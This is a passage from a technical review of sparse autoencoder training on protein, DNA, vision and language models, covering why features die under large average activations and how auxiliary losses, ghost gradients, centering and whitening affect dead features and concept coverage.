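Simon and colleagues saw the same pattern in AlphaFold3, a layer of ESM3 and a layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of outranked features fell by 79 percentage points and the share of never-positive features rose by 76. After 100,000 training steps, the bias accounted for less than 0.3% of the average in all three models.

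#### Why the bias learns so slowly

One cause is that changing a weight has a much bigger effect than changing the bias by the same amount. Suppose a dimension has the value 1,000 on every token. Raising a feature's weight on that dimension by 0.001 raises the pre-activation by 1, but raising the bias by 0.001 moves the reconstruction by only 0.001. The features therefore capture the average long before the bias does.

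Larger gradients on the weights don't fully explain this. Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with an optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, and the features still captured the average within a few thousand steps, whatever its length. After a million steps, the bias had learned about 60% of the average when the average's length was 10, and had barely moved when the length was 200.

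The other cause is that features reconstruct the average activation in place of the bias, which leaves little error to push the bias in a consistent direction. When Simon and colleagues froze all the other weights, the bias learned 99% of the average within about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

Recovery therefore depends on the actual length of the average activation as well as on γ. In AlphaFold3, that length is about 80,000. Adam, which Gao and colleagues use to train TopK SAEs, moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. The highest learning rate that Simon and colleagues tried on real models was 0.001. At that rate, 100,000 steps can move one coordinate of the bias by only about 100, which is about 0.1% of the distance if most of the offset lies in a single dimension.

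A higher learning rate for the bias alone might help. Gao and colleagues say this rate should in theory be proportional to the length of the activations, but they found that a very wide range of values worked. Their bias needed to change less during training because they rescaled every activation to length 1 and started the bias at a typical activation.

### What the auxiliary loss can revive

Gao and colleagues' extra loss for dead features, known as AuxK, uses only those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error that the live features leave and $\hat{e}$ for the dead features' reconstruction of it, the total loss is

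$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1/32. It adds only about 10% to the computation.

AuxK can't help a feature that is never positive. The SAE sets negative pre-activations to zero before computing $\hat{e}$, so such a feature contributes nothing to $\hat{e}$ and gets no gradient from the extra loss either. Yet when Simon and colleagues added AuxK with a γ of 20, the number of never-positive features fell most, while outranked features revived about as quickly as they did without AuxK.

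AuxK prevents collateral death by giving outranked features a gradient while the value needed to be selected is falling, which keeps them above zero. On the artificial activations, it kept collateral death close to zero up to a γ of about 20. This was not because the bias learned faster, since it learned at the same rate with and without AuxK.

At γ = 30, AuxK no longer helped, and about as many features crossed below zero as without it. Many other features had never been positive, even at the start, and AuxK can't revive those at any γ. This explains why AuxK can revive nearly the whole dictionary on one model but only part of it on another.

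Gao and colleagues report that AuxK removes almost all dead features by the end of training. Their bias already started near the average activation, so an offset would have kept few of their features from ever being positive. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to the text vectors used in medical search, reports that a similar auxiliary loss also worked well. In an SAE with 9,216 features for a Gemini embedding model, the loss reduced the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 with 64 active features per text, and from 1,296 to 184 with 128. Reductions this large would be surprising if these vectors had a very high γ.

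The same experiments show that fewer features die when more can be active. Without the auxiliary loss, the share of dead features was 29% with 64 active features, 14% with 128 and 4% with 256. This is consistent with the TopK formula, since a larger $k$ lowers the threshold a feature must reach to be active. *SynthSAEBench* found more dead features in its BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at about 15 active features per sample, even with an auxiliary loss. It attributes this to training having settled on a poor solution, so a large average activation may not be the only reason AuxK falls short.

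### Ghost gradients and other remedies

Ghost gradients, an older method, do give a gradient to features that are never positive. Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton introduced them in the January 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes. At each training step, they run the SAE a second time using only the dead features, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. They scale the output to half the length of the reconstruction error and train the dead features to match that error.

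The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a feature with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. Because the output starts shorter than the error it should match, the gradient tends to push pre-activations up. Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead features, and often none.

Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients partially helped ReLU SAEs on some models but didn't fix the feature deaths caused by a large average activation. They suspect, but haven't established, that the gradient is too small because the exponential of a very negative number is close to zero. The scaling step in the original recipe should correct the gradient's total size, but nearly all of it would still go to the dead features with pre-activations closest to zero. A feature with a pre-activation of −5 gets about $10^{19}$ times the weight of one at −50.

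The scaling couldn't help a model like AlphaFold3. With an average activation of length 80,000 in 384 dimensions, a typical shift is about 4,000, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds $e^{-4000}$ to zero.

Anthropic's researchers also became less confident in the method. In a follow-up on their Transformer Circuits Thread website, they described a big improvement on one-layer language models but little difference on larger ones. According to *Circuits Updates* (2024), bug fixes and other changes had made several of their earlier improvements unnecessary by March 2024. In April, *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that the researchers no longer used ghost gradients or reset dead features, because less than 1% of features were dead at the end of training.

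That result limits how large γ can be in the language models they studied. In the April design, the encoder doesn't subtract the shared bias, and both kinds of bias start at zero. A feature that is never positive therefore cannot revive, because its weights and bias get no gradient and the shared bias affects only the output. So if under 1% of features were dead at the end, under 1% were never positive at the start. Anthropic counted a feature as dead after 10 million inactive samples, for which $C$ is 5.2, so the formula implies a γ below about 2.2. This estimate assumes that the signals don't have heavy tails, but it fits the low γ that Simon and colleagues measured in GPT-2. A recipe that works on models with a low γ could fail badly on ESM3.

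The January 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a later recipe that deals with the shift more directly. Before training, the researchers use a sample of activations to choose a separate encoder bias for each feature, so that each of the $n$ features is active on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of the sample. With a million features, each is active on 1% of the sample. A feature with a shift of −500 gets a bias large enough to cancel it. The researchers think this step is important for avoiding dead features.

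Anthropic also adds a small penalty for inactive features, which it found extremely helpful. The penalty is proportional to how far a feature's pre-activation lies below its threshold, so it pushes the pre-activation up equally hard at −5 and at −500. With ghost gradients, the push fades exponentially as the pre-activation falls. Anthropic hasn't systematically tested every part of this recipe separately, so it's unclear how much each of the two steps contributes.

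### Different death rates for the same model

Simon and colleagues' figures for AlphaFold3 and ESM3 can look contradictory because they come from different layers and stages of training. All the figures below are for TopK SAEs with 8,192 features and $k = 64$.

| Model and layer | Stage | Dead features |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | Untrained | 99% |
| AlphaFold3 | Trained, study of recovery | 98% |
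| AlphaFold3 | Trained, comparison of models | 72% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | Untrained | 99% |
| ESM3, layer 9 | Untrained | About 98% |
| ESM3, layer 9 | Trained | 83% |
| ESM3, layer 24 | Trained | About 75% |
| ESM3, layer 24 | Trained with AuxK | About 25% |

The figures of 98% and 99% before training are close to what the formula gives for a γ of 15, the approximate value for both AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3. With the same amount of training, the ESM3 layer recovered somewhat, but AlphaFold3 did not. Simon and colleagues attribute this difference to the length of the average activation, which is about 500 in the ESM3 layer and 160 times as large in AlphaFold3.

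Training length is a likely reason that AlphaFold3's two figures after training differ. Simon and colleagues' standard run on real models lasts 100,000 steps, but they trained for a million in one comparison across models. Even a million steps would leave the bias far from AlphaFold3's average, but outranked features can revive without any change in the bias. The formula suggests that 59% of features are outranked at the start and only 39% are never positive. If 72% of features were dead after training, a little under half of the outranked ones would have revived and stayed alive.

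Layer 24 of ESM3 provides a rough test of whether AuxK saves outranked features but not those that were never positive. The layer's γ is about 8, so the formula predicts that 30% of its features are never positive at the start. The formula tends to predict 5% to 9% too many in the heavy-tailed part of the network, which includes this layer, so the true share is probably in the twenties. If the account of AuxK is right, about that share should remain dead, and 25% do. The match could be a coincidence because it comes from a single layer. The results for this layer also suggest that γ alone doesn't determine how much AuxK helps. AuxK reduced the share of dead features by 50 points here, even though there was almost no collateral death to prevent on artificial activations with a γ of 8.

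## Whether centering and whitening produce better features

If a large average activation leaves features unused, subtracting it before training should keep them alive. Simon and colleagues tried this on the models in their survey, and it worked on nearly all of them. There is less evidence on whether the extra live features are good.

### Centering through the starting bias

An SAE already subtracts its bias $b$ from each activation before encoding. Simon and colleagues center the activations by initializing this bias to a typical activation $\mu$ instead of zero. A feature's pre-activation is then $w \cdot (x - \mu)$ from the first training step, without the constant shift $w \cdot \mu$. This has the same effect as subtracting $\mu$ from the data, but it adds no computation, and training can still adjust the bias.

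The earlier network has activations (10, 1) and (10, −1). Subtracting a starting bias of (10, 0) gives the encoder inputs of (0, 1) and (0, −1). Before centering, feature B, with direction (−0.6, 0.8), had negative pre-activations on both kinds of token. They are now 0.8 and −0.8, so the feature can distinguish the two kinds.

On layer 24 of ESM3, centering kept the share of dead features near zero throughout training, whereas AuxK still left about a quarter of features dead. On AlphaFold3, centering lowered the share of features dead before training from 99% to 1%. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, which have low outlier severity (γ). Centering also made the choice of learning rate less important.

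Bricken and colleagues had already centered activations by initializing the bias at the average activation, but later Anthropic recipes left this step out. Gao and colleagues noted only that it "helps training" and did not test how much. Simon and colleagues went further by explaining when centering matters.

### Why the average can be the wrong center

Outlier tokens can pull the average away from the typical activation. If a dimension is close to 10 on 98 tokens and equals 1,000 on two others, its average is about 29.8. Centering subtracts that average, which moves the 98 ordinary tokens to about −19.8, about twice as far from zero as they were before.

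Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, which is the point $m$ with the smallest total distance to all the activations, $\sum_i \|x_i - m\|$. The average instead minimizes the total squared distance, which gives distant tokens much more influence. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, so in this example it is about 10 and the offset disappears.

The average and the geometric median are nearly the same for 15 of the 19 models. For the other four, outlier tokens made the average 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. The table shows the share of features that are dead in untrained SAEs, for the layer of each model where the choice of center mattered most.

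| Model and layer | No centering | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

On three of these layers, centering on the average was worse than not centering. The geometric median is the safer default, and Simon and colleagues estimate it from only 500 tokens.

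### Centering with other types of SAE

The number of dead features can't be the only measure of success, because an SAE can always keep its features alive by activating them more often, which reduces the sparsity that was supposed to make them interpretable. In JumpReLU SAEs, centering reduced dead features from 62.8% to zero on DINOv2-L, with sparsity close to the target, and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also eliminated dead features on AlphaFold3 and Evo 1, but there the SAEs had more than 640 active features per token instead of the intended 64.

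Centering also doesn't prevent features from dying later in training. In a centered ReLU SAE for Stable Diffusion 3.5, every feature started out alive, but the strongest L1 penalty that Simon and colleagues tried killed about 80% of them. A learning rate that is too high can also kill features.

### Recovering known features

With artificial activations, researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right features. Simon and colleagues did this with the 100 known directions from their tests of the formulas, at a γ of 40, using SAEs with 100 features. For each known direction, they found the most similar feature direction in the SAE. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

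A hundred random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the uncentered SAE had found almost nothing. Centering clearly succeeded here, but the conditions were favourable because the activations really are sparse sums of a few directions and γ is far above the value of about 15 measured on AlphaFold3.

Simon and colleagues applied SAEs with 16 active features per token to layer 24 of ESM3. They counted how many of 187 Swiss-Prot concepts had at least one matching feature with an F1 score above 0.7. The 187 were the concepts from a list of 833 that ESM-2 features had already matched with an F1 above 0.3.

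| Dictionary size | Concepts covered, uncentered | Concepts covered, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary covers more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. Centering is therefore useful for someone who wants features for known protein biology.

### More live features or better ones?

Simon and colleagues conclude that the features of centered SAEs are also of higher quality. The concept counts don't establish this, because the uncentered dictionaries contain so many dead features. In a separate comparison on ESM3 with 64 active features per token, only about 1,400 of 8,192 uncentered features were alive. Even fewer may have been alive in the concept test, since allowing only 16 active features makes each feature harder to select. The centered dictionary of 2,048 features could therefore have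 had more live features than the uncentered one of 8,192.

Doubling the centered dictionary from 2,048 to 4,096 features added 21 concepts, and doubling it again added 6. If doubling also adds at least 21 concepts at smaller sizes, a centered dictionary of about 1,000 features would cover at most 79 concepts, not many more than the 73 covered by the largest uncentered dictionary. The number of live features could therefore explain most of the difference between the centered and uncentered results. This estimate extrapolates from three results with no range across seeds, so it is only a reason to doubt that centering itself explains the difference.

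Results with layer normalization suggest that having more live features doesn't by itself make an SAE's features better. This method rescales every token's activation to the same length, $\sqrt{d}$. It doesn't remove the offset, but it can shorten a very long average activation, making it easier for the bias to learn. On ESM3, normalization reduced dead features to about 20%, but the SAE covered fewer known biological concepts than one trained without normalization or centering.

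A direct test would be to count the live features in an uncentered SAE, train a centered SAE with that many, and compare their concept coverage.

#### Monosemanticity scores

Simon and colleagues also calculated monosemanticity scores, which use a separate model to measure the similarity between the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. They used ESM-2 to score the features of ESM3 and a CLIP model to score those of DINOv3.

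On ESM3, about 1,400 uncentered features scored above zero, compared with roughly 5,000 centered ones, but centering only doubled the number that scored above 0.5. A centered feature with a nonzero score was therefore a little over half as likely to score above 0.5 as an uncentered one. Centering produced more high-scoring features, apparently by keeping more features alive rather than by making the typical live feature more specific.

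On DINOv3, almost no features had a meaningful score without centering, while with centering most of the dictionary had nonzero scores. Much of this improvement comes from having fewer dead features, which score zero by default. The average score is also a weak test of what the features have learned, since Klotz and colleagues found that it barely differed between trained and untrained SAEs on two vision models.

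### Evo 1 and low effective rank

Centering left most features dead in layer 14 of Evo 1, one of the middle layers that Simon and colleagues studied. Before training, 96% of features were dead without centering and 73% with it. About 58% were still dead after training. No feature was permanently negative any more, so these were all dead because other features outranked them on every token.

This happens because four of Evo 1's 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions of variation) account for 99% of the variance in its activations. Features that point partly along those four get large pre-activations and take nearly all the places in the top $k$.

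A small example shows how this happens and how whitening prevents it. Suppose a network with two dimensions has four equally common activations that average zero. Feature A has the direction (0.8, −0.6), feature B (−0.8, −0.6) and feature C (0, 1). The SAE keeps one feature per token.

| Activation | A | B | C | Selected | Whitened activation | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
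| (10, 1) | 7.4 | −8.6 | 1 | A | (1, 1) | 0.2 | −1.4 | 1 | C |
| (10, −1) | 8.6 | −7.4 | −1 | A | (1, −1) | 1.4 | −0.2 | −1 | A |
| (−10, 1) | −8.6 | 7.4 | 1 | B | (−1, 1) | −1.4 | 0.2 | 1 | C |
| (−10, −1) | −7.4 | 8.6 | −1 | B | (−1, −1) | −0.2 | 1.4 | −1 | B |

Before whitening, feature C, the one that separates tokens by their second coordinate, is dead. Dividing the first coordinate by its standard deviation, 10, puts the two coordinates on the same scale, and all three features become active.

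To measure how many directions the activations really use, Simon and colleagues calculate the effective rank. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If the variance is spread equally over $m$ directions, the effective rank is $m$. In the example, the variances are 100 and 1, so the effective rank is 1.06 before whitening and 2 after. For Evo 1, the effective rank is about 3.

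### PCA whitening

PCA whitening makes this adjustment in a space of any size. Write the covariance matrix of the activations as $\Sigma = E D E^{\top}$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances. The whitened activation is

$$x_{\text{white}} = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu).$$

Whitening subtracts the average activation, rotates the result so that each principal component becomes a coordinate, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Rescaling the original dimensions without the rotation doesn't work as well, because the dimensions stay correlated. On Evo 1, this simpler method reduced dead features only from 73% to 49%.

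Simon and colleagues found no dead features in untrained SAEs after whitening, on any of the 19 models. The table shows the eight models whose worst layer after centering had an effective rank below 2% of the number of dimensions.

| Model and layer | Effective rank / dimensions | Dead, uncentered | Dead, centered | Dead, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
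| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM-2 3B, layer 1 | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| ProGen2-base, layer 1 | 1.44% | 59.5% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ProGen2-large, layer 1 | 1.85% | 51.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

Simon and colleagues suggest that centering alone leaves many dead features when this ratio is below about 2%. But three of these eight layers have almost no dead features, so a low ratio only suggests that there may be many. Researchers can check by centering an untrained SAE and counting its dead features, which takes little computation.

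Whitening also changes what the SAE learns. If training measures the error on whitened activations, every principal component counts equally. On Evo 1, the four components with 99% of the variance would then account for only about 0.1% of the error to be reduced. Training would mostly reduce error in the components with the remaining 1% of the variance, which may contain subtle biology or mostly noise. It isn't clear which, because Simon and colleagues did not run their concept or monosemanticity tests on whitened SAEs.

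Partial whitening may be enough. Simon and colleagues replaced each variance $\lambda$ with $\lambda^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 1$ is full whitening. On Evo 1, the number of dead features fell to zero at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. At that value, a component that started with 10,000 times the variance of another still has about 40 times as much, so SAE training continues to give some extra weight to the high-variance directions.

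### Starting features in the active directions

Researchers can also change the SAE's starting weights instead of the activations. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proposes Active Subspace Initialization, which projects random initial feature directions onto the principal components with the most variance. Every feature then starts in the part of the space that the activations occupy. The method does not change the training loss.

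They developed the method for the outputs of attention layers in language models. For an SAE with a million features on Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced dead features from 87% to below 1%, but only when combined with SparseAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's past gradients, which becomes outdated while a feature is inactive. If the feature then activates, the outdated average can cause an update that makes it inactive again. SparseAdam does not update this average while the gradient is zero.

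At very large dictionary sizes, Active Subspace Initialization without SparseAdam left more dead features than AuxK but reconstructed the activations better. Many of the features AuxK revives seem to contribute little. This is further evidence that the number of live features is a poor measure of an SAE's quality.

The method doesn't help much on Evo 1. Wang and colleagues keep 768 principal components by default, but Evo 1's first few would still dominate. Simon and colleagues got few dead features only when they kept one or two components. All 8,192 features then start on a single line or plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

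Wang and colleagues report that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with 0.07% for Evo 1. Part of the gap arises because they calculate effective rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives higher values. In the two-dimensional example, the effective rank would be 1.36 instead of 1.06.

### Whitening on language models

The most detailed test of whether whitening improves features comes from language models. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with and without whitening, at two dictionary sizes and several sparsity levels. They scored the SAEs with SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

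Three of the tests concern the features. The first measures how well the single best feature predicts a label, averaged over 35 tasks. The second removes features to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a profession. The third removes the features linked to one class and measures whether predictions for the other classes stay accurate. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

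| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Variation explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Best single feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening clearly improved the single-feature predictions for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, but on the two removal tests it helped only the ReLU SAEs. The paper's introduction reports a 372% gain on the last test. This is the ReLU SAE's rise from 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below the 0.141 of an ordinary TopK SAE.

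Whitening also more than doubled the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover, from 2.0% to 4.6% with ReLU and from 1.0% to 3.2% with TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening makes the SAE use capacity on noisy directions. That explanation doesn't fit their method very well, because they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so high-variance directions still affect the loss most.

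Whitening includes centering, and Sarawatula and Klindt did not test centering alone. Centering probably contributed little on Pythia, since Simon and colleagues found that it barely changed the number of dead features there. The gain in single-feature prediction therefore more likely comes from equalizing the variances. This benefit would be separate from preventing feature death, but nobody has shown that it carries over to proteins or DNA.

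### Whitening on cell-microscopy models

In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2024) give a different reason to whiten. They wanted features from microscope images that capture how cells change when biologists disable a gene, but most of the variation between cell images has other causes, such as the stage of the cells' division cycle.

They therefore calculated the average and the principal components from untreated control cells only, and used them to whiten the activations of all cells. This shrinks directions in which untreated cells vary a lot, so differences caused by disabling a gene become relatively larger. Unlike ordinary whitening, this method uses knowledge about the experiment to choose which variation the SAE should ignore.

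They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on activations of masked autoencoders, vision transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of an image. They used two methods, a TopK SAE and iterative codebook feature learning (ICFL), which has no trained encoder. ICFL selects five features that fit the activation, subtracts their contribution, and repeats this up to 20 times. The table shows how many features were active on fewer than one in 100,000 inputs late in training.

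| | Without whitening | With whitening |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 7,640 (93%) | 8,026 (98%) |
| ICFL | 55 (0.7%) | 341 (4%) |

Donhauser and colleagues found that whitening increased the number of nearly unused features for both methods, the opposite of Simon and colleagues' result. This may be because Simon and colleagues counted features before training, while Donhauser and colleagues counted them near the end, when they also found the whitened TopK SAE to be unstable. Whitening with statistics from control cells may also have contributed, because it doesn't guarantee that the activations of treated cells have an average of zero or equal variances, and it may even move their average further from zero.

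With whitening, the reconstructions were less similar to the original activations but kept more of the biological information. Donhauser and colleagues trained linear probes to identify cell types, disabled genes and other labels from the reconstructed activations. Accuracy was clearly lower without whitening for both the TopK SAE and ICFL. With whitening, the TopK SAE did about as well as ICFL, even though 98% of the TopK SAE's features were nearly unused. Probe accuracy measures how much information survives reconstruction, but a few features can carry a lot of that information without being easy to interpret. ICFL's features were more selective for individual cell types and disabled genes than the TopK SAE's.

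One ICFL feature responded to images in which biologists had disabled genes that help cells stick together. An expert examined five such images and marked 31 cells that seemed unaffected by the treatment. The feature's direction matched the image poorly at 27 of them, so it distinguished most of these cells from their neighbours even though it was learned without labels for single cells. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only five images, which Donhauser and colleagues chose because they matched the feature strongly.

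Other vision researchers routinely whiten activations. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) describes whitening image-generator activations with statistics from the first few training batches. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) provides a useful control by comparing different rotations of whitened activations from a microscopy model. Rotating whitened data leaves every variance equal, so if random directions did as well as learned ones, the improvement would come from the whitening alone.

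### Steering, stability and published dictionaries

Simon and colleagues did not test whether centering makes features better for steering, but there is some reason to expect it would. In an uncentered SAE, the features that reconstruct the average activation are active on nearly every token, so removing one also removes part of a constant that later layers may depend on. With centering, the bias supplies that constant. A simple test would be to steer ESM3 with the best helix feature from each kind of SAE, using edits of the same length.

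With a whitened SAE, edits of equal size in the whitened space can change the model's original activations by very different amounts. In the two-dimensional example, adding 1 to feature A changes the original activation by (8, −0.6), while adding 1 to feature C changes it by only (0, 1). Researchers should therefore measure an edit's strength after undoing the whitening.

It is also unknown whether the features that centering keeps alive would recur with a different seed. In language models, Paulo and Belrose found that seeds shared a smaller proportion of features in the larger of two dictionaries, so many of the thousands of additional live features might appear with only one seed. Training two centered and two uncentered SAEs on the same layer of ESM3, with different seeds within each pair, would answer this if the comparison covered only live features.

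Centering would be most practical to test on the published dictionaries that biologists already use. InterProt's TopK SAEs for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 are good candidates, because 92% of features in an untrained SAE on that model's first layer were dead without centering, and none were dead with it. Retraining InterProt's SAEs with only the starting bias changed would show whether more protein families get their own feature. For the Evo 2 SAE, researchers should first measure γ and the effective rank, because centering alone won't be enough if Evo 2's activations resemble Evo 1's.
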